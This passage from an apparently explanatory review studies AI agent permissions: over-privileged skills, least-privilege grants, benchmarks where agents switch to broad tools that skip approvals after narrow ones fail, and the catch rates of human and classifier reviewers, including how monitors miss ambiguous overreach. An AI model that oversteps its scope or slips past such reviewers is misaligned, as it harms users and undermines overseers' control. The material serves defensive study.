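Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unavailable packages. Their system found suspicious actions in 8,328 of these and confirmed over-privileged behavior in 6,590, or 9.6% of the 68,312. Human reviewers checked 300 of the confirmed skills and judged 94.16% of the verdicts correct, after weighting the sample. At that rate, about 6,200 of the 6,590 would be genuine. The system also missed five of the 100 over-privileged skills in a separate labeled set.

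Over-privileged actions usually came from the written instructions, which caused them in 5,541 skills. Scripts caused them in 1,498, and 449 skills had both problems. A security scanner that reads only code would miss most of these skills. The main problem was collecting or sending too much data in 45% of the confirmed skills, and running commands or other operations that the task did not require in the other 55%.

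SkillScope also generated 16,743 user requests specifically to reach the suspicious actions. Of these, 7,033 (42%) triggered over-privileged behavior, but because the requests were targeted, that is not the rate a user would encounter in daily work.

Many of the excessive actions are legitimate in other tasks. When Wu and colleagues deleted the confirmed actions, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. When they instead added conditions allowing each action only if the request called for it, agents completed all 249, and the number of over-privileged cases fell by 88.56%. Part of that protection is text the model must follow, so it does not meet Anderson's requirements for an access check.

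The 9.6% of skills is not comparable with the 1% of cloud permissions or the 99.8% of workflows, because a skill can stay within its task while the agent running it holds a token for every file in the company. That skill would pass Wu and colleagues' test, but an attacker who took control of the agent could still use the token.

### When several grants are the smallest

Least privilege seems to require an administrator to choose the smallest grant that is sufficient for a task. Xu used tables from Google and Microsoft to test whether a single smallest grant exists. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations, which Google calls methods, in 517 programming interfaces. Microsoft's table covers 919 permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and user directories in Microsoft 365.

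Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations, such as everything a program can do with one type of resource. For each task, he looked for minimal grants, which are sufficient grants whose footprint does not strictly contain that of another sufficient grant. If a task has only one minimal footprint, least privilege gives a unique answer. Otherwise the minimal footprints form an antichain, a set in which no member contains another.

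Several minimal grants existed for 3.2% of Google's resource tasks and for 29.8% to 33.3% of Microsoft Graph tasks. The Graph figure depends on whether the program acts for a work account, for a personal account or on its own behalf. The 33.3% figure is for personal accounts and is based on only 24 tasks. Google's lower rate is consistent with its finer division of scopes within each service.

One of the Google examples is the task of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, a service for storing and analyzing large data sets. Two grants are minimal:

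| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods counted as changing something | 144 | 61 |

Neither footprint contains the other. The read-only grant includes at least 565 − 286 = 279 methods that the BigQuery grant lacks, and the BigQuery grant includes at least 144 − 61 = 83 state-changing methods that the read-only grant lacks. Some of the 61 methods counted as state-changing in the read-only grant may in fact only read, because Xu classifies methods mostly by the type of web request they use.

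A firm that worries about damaged data would prefer the read-only grant, which allows less than half as many state-changing methods as the BigQuery grant. A firm with confidential records elsewhere in Google's cloud might prefer the BigQuery grant, which covers 17 fewer services. The task needs only operations that both grants allow, but Google does not offer a narrower scope limited to their overlap.

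The choice of grant can greatly affect how much an agent is able to do. One minimal grant for editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel allows 6 operations, and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, minimal grants allow from 248 to 12,247 operations. Each of these grants satisfies the principle of least privilege in the sense that no grant sufficient for the same task allows a strict subset of its operations.

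Xu built the tasks from the vendors' tables, not from records of agents at work. A firm whose agents mostly perform tasks with a single minimum permission would seldom face the problem. He also found no such cases in 1,500 tasks from a third collection of interfaces, because most of the documentation for those interfaces records how a program logs in, not how much it may do afterwards.

### What this does to a privilege score

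Many benchmarks and administrative tools reduce a grant to one number. In the BigQuery example, suppose each read counts as 1 and each change as w. The BigQuery grant allows 142 reads and 144 changes, so it scores 142 + 144w. The read-only grant scores 504 + 61w. The BigQuery grant scores higher only when w is above about 4.4.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* illustrates its scheme with a weight of 3. At that weight, the BigQuery grant scores 574 and the read-only grant scores 687, so the BigQuery grant looks smaller. Raising the weight to 5 reverses the order, with 809 for the read-only grant and 862 for the BigQuery grant. The right weight depends on what the firm wants to protect, so it can't be determined from the tables, and a reader shown only a single score would not see that this choice had been made.

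Xu compared minimal grants on four measures: how many operations they allow, how many of those change something, how many services they reach and whether they include administrative functions. In 28.7% of the Google pairs, one grant was narrower on at least one measure but broader on another. For Microsoft Graph, the share was 23.4% when programs acted for work accounts and 15.7% when they acted on their own behalf.

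Microsoft publishes a privilege level from 1 to 4 for almost every Graph permission. In the same two modes, it gave the same level to 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs in which neither grant contains the other. These pairs have no correct order, so equal levels may be reasonable for them. But Microsoft also gave the same level to about 61% of pairs in which one footprint strictly contains the other, and those pairs do have a correct order. Much of the problem is therefore that a four-level scale is coarse.

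One pair of permissions at level 4 can each list and create OAuth permission grants, but one reaches 355 endpoints (separate operations in Graph) and the other reaches 11. Xu uses the pair to show how much permissions at the same level can differ in reach. A high level for the narrow permission is still defensible, because its holder can create grants and may therefore have far more access at the end of a task than at the beginning. Permissions that can change in this way make safety hard to predict in the model of Harrison and colleagues.

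Vendors could remove many of the incomparable pairs by offering intermediate permissions. Xu traces 41.3% to 66.9% of these pairs, depending on the table, to differences in how finely vendors divide their permissions. He recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant, even when software has computed a minimal one.

### Which tools agents use when a narrow one fails

Agents often face easier choices than the BigQuery one, because one of the available tools is clearly narrower and still sufficient. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios that test whether agents choose such a tool. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, and the reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege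 was ambiguous.

The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second succeeds. The broad tools work immediately. The agent has up to five turns, and its instructions allow it to retry a tool or try another. An agent fails the test if it uses any broad tool before trying every narrow one. The student enrolled through an administrative tool was one of these cases.

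Six of the eleven models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, also a small model. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. The breakdown by type of risk implies a rate of about 2.6% for Claude, or 14 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models, so these figures show that the behavior occurs but may not reflect how often it occurs now.

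Failures with narrow tools made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a broad one. It chose a broad tool immediately in five of 544 runs (0.9%), after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The increase is steeper than the raw counts suggest, because fewer runs remained at each stage. At most 539 runs remained after the first stage, so the 13 are at least 2.4% of those. At most 526 remained after the second, so the 35 are at least 6.7%.

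These counts come from the same runs, and the benchmark has no matching set of scenarios without failures. A run that reaches a second narrow tool may also differ from one that succeeds on a simple retry. Still, several other models showed the same pattern, and an obvious explanation is that after an error, an agent cannot be sure the narrow tool will ever work, while the broad tool offers another way to finish the task.

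Most models used a broad tool more often when it bypassed a safeguard than when it affected additional people or systems. Qwen3.5-397B used the broad tool in 45.7% of scenarios where the tool skipped a safety check or approval step, and in 13.1% of scenarios where it extended the action to more users, resources or systems. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, however, had their highest rates with tools that made lasting changes when temporary ones would do. Counting operations would not capture these distinctions, since one call that skips an approval may be enough to cause harm.

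### Teaching agents to prefer narrow tools

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably teach it to use narrow tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested a safety training method called AgentAlign on two small models:

| Model | Harmfulness score before and after | Unnecessary use of broad tools before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 → 10.5 | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 → 6.7 | 50.4% → 60.7% |

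Both models became far less willing to carry out harmful requests, but Qwen used broad tools more often than before. The requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so a model that has learned to recognize dangerous requests has nothing to refuse. It has to notice the difference between two acceptable ways of fulfilling a request.

A written instruction reduced the use of broad tools more directly. The researchers told models to prefer tools with minimal privileges, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary and retry at the same privilege level before moving up. The effect weakened as failures accumulated.

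Training aimed at the problem worked better. The researchers first trained three Qwen3 models on examples of agents that compared permissions and kept trying narrow tools after an error. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. A model gained 1 point for succeeding with only narrow tools and lost 1 point for using a broad tool before trying every narrow one. It gained 0.3 points for using a broad tool after trying all the narrow ones, so the training did not treat every escalation as a mistake.

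Afterwards, Qwen3-8B used broad tools unnecessarily in 27.02% of scenarios, down from 64.9%. A smaller version that writes out its reasoning before it acts did best, at 18.93%, while a third model's rate was 39.71%. The models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed little.

The training scenarios were new but used the same simulation, in which a narrow tool always works on the second call. A model could improve by learning to retry once, without learning much about privilege. Real services sometimes stay down for hours, and nobody tested the trained models on long outages. Even in the familiar simulation, Qwen3-8B still used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than a quarter of scenarios.

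### Choosing the least when told to

Models did far better when Xu asked them directly for the smallest grant. He gave six frontier models 285 Microsoft Graph tasks, each with a shuffled list of minimal and larger grants, and told them to choose the grant that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

This result does not contradict ToolPrivBench, because the two tests differ in almost every respect:

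| | ToolPrivBench | Xu's test |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A tool to use | A grant to hold |
| Instruction | Complete the task | Take the least additional authority |
| Obstacles | Narrow tools fail at first | None |
| Decisions | Up to five turns | One |
| Mistake | Using a broad tool while a narrow one is untried | Choosing a grant whose footprint strictly contains a smaller sufficient one |

The models also differ, since ToolPrivBench includes several small ones, but the instruction probably explains much of the difference in results. Xu's models only had to compare the options, whereas an agent in ToolPrivBench had a task to finish and no reminder to limit its privileges. Similarly, agents began to overreach when Qu and colleagues removed the statement of scope from the prompts.

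Xu's test may also have been easy. Some of the larger grants were a minimal grant with one more permission added, which a model can recognize without knowing what any of the permissions do. Real requests for excessive access may not follow this pattern. An agent in real use also has to write its own request, and it may ask for too little or name a scope that does not exist.

The 99.0% looks less impressive on Xu's four measures. In 22.1% of decisions, the model chose a grant when another option was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose one grant reaches 200 operations in five services and another reaches 20 in one service, including one that the first lacks. Neither footprint contains the other, so both can count as minimal. If the smaller grant also allows less to be changed and has no more administrative functions, no weighting of the four measures would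 favor the larger one.

The models chose a grant that was smallest on all four measures in 66.7% of decisions. Some lists contained no such grant, so not all the other choices were mistakes. The measures also don't account for confidentiality, so a grant with more operations might be safer if those operations involve less sensitive data. An agent that had to justify its choice would need to know what the data is, and permission names seldom show that.

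In a separate test, Xu found that models chose narrower grants more often when they could see how many operations each grant allowed. All the grants on offer were minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, they chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. Adding the counts raised this to 79.9% and reduced the share of choices that another option matched or beat on every measure from 32.3% to 12.9%. With the counts, three of the six models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, while the other three did so in 53.1% to 76.5% of decisions. Developers could show agents the same counts when the agents request access, although some models would evidently make little use of them.

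### When an agent grants permissions to others

An agent that uses a broad tool unnecessarily may not make a lasting change to anyone's permissions. The effect lasts longer when the agent's task is to set up access for someone else. In the billing case at Anthropic, the user wanted read-only access, but the role that auto mode blocked included control at the root, or top level, of the cloud account.

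This choice was clearer than the one in the BigQuery example. Full control of an account includes the right to read its bills, so any reasonable measure would rank full control as the broader permission. Anthropic presents the case as one of three that its check prevented, and doesn't report how often Claude makes such choices.

If the role had been granted, the person or program that received it could have read the bills as intended. Nothing would have failed, so nobody would have had an immediate reason to review the permissions. The account could have kept administrative control for years while using only a tiny part of it, like the super admins in Microsoft's figures.

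## How much human review adds, and what replaces it

Removing human approval makes an agent more dangerous only if the people approving its actions were stopping the bad ones. In Anthropic's billing case, the user relied on auto mode. If they had been approving each action by hand, the request for the administrative role would have been one more permission prompt, and users accept nearly all of those.

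### Who reviews, when, and with what power

The degree of automation depends on who reviews an action, whether they review it before or after it runs, and what power they have to stop it. At stage two, the office assistant's user can still decline to send a draft. At stage three, the user may discover that a contract went to the wrong address only when reading the sent mail on Friday, too late to stop it.

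| Arrangement | Who reviews | When | Power to stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user | Before | Can refuse |
| Rules set in advance | Software that applies the user's rules | Before | "Never" blocks the action, "ask" passes the decision to the user |
| Automated review | A second model | Before | Can block the action or ask the user |
| Review of results | The user | After | None, unless somebody can undo the action |
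| No review | Nobody | Never | None, though a service may still refuse the call |

Products combine these arrangements. Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code uses both the user's rules and a classifier. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode began as an option, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward.

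A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that it stops before they run. If the catch rate is c, removing the reviewer multiplies the number of harmful actions that run by 1/(1 − c). Removing a reviewer that catches 90% therefore increases that number tenfold, while removing one that catches 10% increases it by about 11%. The rate of false blocks matters too, because a reviewer that refuses everything stops all the harmful actions but also all the useful ones.

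### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone proves little, because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of them probably just wanted a different design, but people evidently read plans and are willing to reject them.

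Auto mode replaced very little manual approval for many users, because they had already stopped seeing most prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Developers' own accounts are only slightly more favourable. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People seldom exaggerate their own carelessness, so they are probably less careful than they say.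 However, 76.6% said they look more closely when the stakes are higher, as with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them.

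That may be right, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Monitoring can redirect a task that takes an hour, but it helps much less with a single call that deletes a database, because the call may finish before anyone can react.

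### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure what manual approval catches, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

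The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

By this measure, removing manual approval without replacing it would let about 16% more dangerous commands run. Replacing it with the classifier would cut the number that run by almost 90%.

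The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it did not, part of the drop may be because testers who get through 50 prompts click faster than others. Fatigue also cannot explain why roughly five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command early in a session.

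Anthropic designed this study of its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that would delete her own work. The clearly dangerous commands in the test also suited a classifier built to recognize them, and the announcement does not include the number of harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. These are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but the gap is so wide that they probably affect its size more than its direction.

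Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the users and their tasks may have differed. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for that mode would be lower even if the two modes were equally safe.

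### How more review can make things worse

A firm might respond to a poor catch rate by sending even more actions to people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how this can backfire. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Reliability therefore falls by two percentage points with each review beyond C, until it reaches a minimum of 20% after 40 extra reviews. Turan applied this rule to 125 actions, with an automated guard that decides which ones the reviewer sees. With C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

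The result follows from the model's assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part in the study. The testers' results suggest that the model greatly overestimates fresh reviewers. Its main point still holds, because attention used on a harmless request is not available for the next one.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument beyond a single session. People who rely on automation get less practice at the work, so they lose the skills they need to notice when something goes wrong. The paper traces this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. It recommends deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of reviewers and training in the signs of fatigue.

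This is also an argument against auto mode, since someone who never sees routine actions may be poorly prepared for the rare one that needs a decision. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how quickly people who supervise agents lose these skills.

### What the automated reviewer misses

Ordinary overreach is harder to recognize than a planted command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported testing a classifier on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

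The miss rate is partly a result of reducing false blocks. A quick first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the real overreach, but it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls at the company. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but let more overreach through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action themselves, though the August study suggests that few people do.

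An independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that 81% of out-of-scope actions went ahead in auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Results from the same 128 tasks help explain why reviewers fail when a request is vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran these routine maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files, with recent versions of three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents' automated reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of authorized ones. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the reviewers. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one.

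Mostly, the reviewers lacked the information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked for the deletion of old files from a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed only the user's own files. Nobody could have worked that out from the request. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

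| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the scope | Authorized actions blocked, without and with the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from the first run because the reviewers had to make their decisions again. Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced one and increased the other.

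Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage questions, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer.

The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, which agrees with Qu and colleagues' findings on written limits. Yang and colleagues took the scope statements from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy user's may be neither. Some errors remained even with these statements. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, nearly always on the grounds that the action was small or easy to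 reverse.

### When people do better

Users know more about what they want than an automated reviewer can learn from the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well 113 people without a software background used that knowledge. They supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of mail, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 served the day's stated goals and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

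One group approved every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of these: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
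| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

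Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the user to decide when the action came up. Users then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Every action involving private data was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without disrupting the day's tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data, though they could not have known which actions would come up.

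It is unclear why people with rules approved more when asked. Users most opposed to a kind of action could rule it out with "never", so the prompts went to more permissive users, but that cannot explain why the group with rules blocked less overall. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules.

In the group with automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, so every failure there happened because a person approved an action. People did not become stricter when they saw fewer prompts, although a day of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to matter much.

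Even so, people who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the share that testers caught in Anthropic's study. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while the testers had to interpret a command. The session was also short, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon saw something questionable. They had answered questions about their preferences beforehand, and supervising the assistant was their only job. A developer who is busy with other work and sees one bad command after dozens of good ones has none of these advantages.

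The two percentages also measure different things. Nobody would want the planted command to run, but some of the overreach was helpful. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. A user who understands a request and agrees to it has arguably extended the task, so her approval is hard to count as a failure of review. The experiment is better evidence that people can judge readable requests about their own affairs than of how much harm they would stop.

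### Reviewing effects instead of commands

A prompt to buy travel insurance for $12 is easier to judge than a shell command, whose effects may depend on other files that it runs. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files. Some reports describe actual damage or leaks, and others weaknesses that could lead to them.

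User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the system run actions without asking for approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not make clear what the command would do. A few reports fall into both groups. Where the chances of recovery were known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to reverse.

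People rarely write a public report about a mistake they undid in a minute, so the share of mistakes that cause permanent harm is probably lower in everyday use. Requiring approval might not have prevented all 80 reported incidents, because people often approve dangerous commands. The 31 are harder to dismiss because those users had a chance to refuse but lacked the information they needed to use it.

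Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The agent works without interruption, and the user reviews all the changes at the end, when they can see which files the agent altered. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the other changes waited for the user's decision. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone.

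An automated reviewer can use the same kind of information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment with no network access. A model then receives a short report of the changes and decides whether to keep them or restore the earlier state.

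On a benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% without any approval step, in 14.8% to 18.8% across five reviewers that read only text, and in 6.7% with Caper, which gives its reviewing model a report of effects. A second benchmark paired 102 dangerous tasks with harmless versions that had the same request and command. Without the report, Caper's reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With it, the model blocked 1.0% of them and let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks.

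Results also depended on when the review happened and who did it. Wu and colleagues tested the staging system from the file study, which shows the agent its own changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm. The test seems to have measured the agent's own corrections without the user's final review, so it is not a fair test of the complete design. It is still a good reason not to let an agent be the only judge of its own changes. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the reviewer, and Caper's low rates may not hold against one.

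### Which actions need a person

People can inspect and reverse much of an agent's work. If the office assistant edits a shared document that keeps old versions, approving each edit beforehand adds little. Automated review can stop the obvious mistakes, and the user can read the finished document. A limit that never varies, such as a ban on opening the payroll folder, is better as a fixed rule than as a question the user must answer every time.

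Payments and emails to outsiders need review before they run because they can't be tried in an isolated copy of the system and then undone. Deletions without a backup and changes to other people's permissions also need review beforehand. Neither an automated reviewer that misses 11% of clearly dangerous commands nor a person who approves requests out of habit is enough by itself for these actions.

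The stronger case for human review depends on keeping approval requests rare. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls made through its API were irreversible. At that rate, the user of an agent that made 1,000 calls a day would have eight to review, few enough to read properly. Claude made the estimate from the context of individual calls, nearly half of which came from software engineering. An office assistant that sends mail and pays bills would make a higher share of irreversible calls, but it could still group its payments into one daily review.

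Human review is also useful for plans, since people do reject them and a plan sets out in one place what the agent intends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step. Plan review is also a good time to settle the scope, which the automated reviewers need as much as the user does. The agent may not follow an approved plan, so its later actions still need checking.

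The content of an approval prompt may matter as much as its frequency. A user who sees only the number and amount of the €1,200 invoice has no reason to refuse payment, even if the assistant copied the bank account from a forged email. If the prompt also shows that the account differs from the one on file and that nobody has confirmed the delivery, the user knows what to check before approving the payment.

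## How the three factors combine

How often a fraudulent payment goes through depends on how many hostile emails arrive, how often the model follows them, what the assistant is allowed to do and how often the user fails to spot the changed bank account and stop the payment. An attack has to get past every step, so the simplest way to combine these factors is to multiply them.

### An illustrative estimate

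For attacks through prompt injection, a rough estimate is:

harmful actions per month = N × f × r × (1 − c)

N is the number of hostile items the agent reads in a month, and f is the share of them that the model follows. The agent's permissions allow it to carry out a share r of the instructions the model follows, and c is the reviewer's catch rate. New connections mostly raise N, broader permissions raise r, and a change in automation changes c.

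The inputs below are invented for the office assistant, except for the catch rates, which come from Anthropic's coding study.

| Office assistant | N | f | r | c | Harmful actions per month | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few connections, narrow permissions, manual approval | 1 | 5% | 20% | 13.6% | 0.0086 | 10 years |
| More connections, broad permissions, manual approval | 5 | 5% | 80% | 13.6% | 0.173 | 6 months |
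| More connections, broad permissions, automated review | 5 | 5% | 80% | 89% | 0.022 | 4 years |

An assistant that encounters five times as many hostile items and has four times the reach takes twenty times as many harmful actions. Automated review stops most of them, but the assistant still takes about two and a half times as many as it did with narrow permissions and an inattentive user.

The catch rates come from paid testers and a classifier handling clearly dangerous shell commands, and may not apply to mail and invoices. People in Yan's experiment, who read plain-language prompts, blocked 59.6% of overreach. With that catch rate, the second row would give about 0.08 harmful actions a month instead of 0.173.

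The 5% success rate matters even more. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. Replacing the 5% with those rates would change the second row to 0.003 and 0.66, a difference of about 200 times, so the choice of model can outweigh everything else in the table.

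Expected loss is the number of harmful actions times the average damage of each, and broad permissions raise both. If a harmful action costs €1,000 when the assistant can only leak a document and €10,000 when it can pay invoices, the expected loss rises from about €9 a month in the first row to about €1,700 in the second. The loss grows by a factor of 200, although the number of harmful actions grows only by a factor of 20.

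Overreach needs a separate estimate because it involves no hostile items. In that estimate, N would be the number of tasks and f the share in which the agent oversteps. A firm would add the result to the figure for attacks.

### When one factor changes another

The table changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, which is hard to do in practice. If each new service asks for approvals, the user sees more prompts and reviews them less carefully. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session. In the second row, that decline would raise harmful actions only from 0.166 to 0.19 a month, because the testers missed most of the harmful commands even when fresh. A decline has a larger effect when the reviewer starts out catching most harmful actions. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, four times as many get through.

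Frequent prompts may also lead users to turn off review. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It adds that approval fatigue was pushing engineers at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, toward bypassing the checks entirely. A firm that only meant to add connections may therefore also end up with more automation. Narrow permissions can have the same effect if the agent has to keep asking for more.

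Multiplication also assumes that errors are independent, and in Anthropic's study they were not. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, compared with about 16 expected if the errors had been independent. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently hard for people too, so adding a second reviewer helped less than that reviewer's own catch rate would suggest.

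Copies of one model probably have even more errors in common, since they share the same weights. Suppose a firm runs 100 assistants on one model, and all of them receive an email with malicious instructions that each has a 5% chance of following. On average, five will follow them, whether or not their errors are correlated. With independent errors, the chance that all 100 do so is practically zero. If the email works either on every copy or on none, that chance is 5%. Real models fall somewhere in between, but the average is the same whether the firm has a few scattered incidents or occasionally loses every mailbox at once. A second copy of the agent's own model may also be a weak reviewer, because text that misleads one copy may well mislead the other.

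### The lethal trifecta

Data theft depends on a complete set of abilities, whereas treating r as a share suggests that each added permission makes a little more harm possible. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists the abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. These are the stores, sources and channels of the route count, and if any of them is zero, no route exists.

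When an assistant gains its first outward channel, the multiplicative estimate might raise r from 20% to 30%, but the risk of a leak rises from zero. A second channel adds less risk because data already has a way out.

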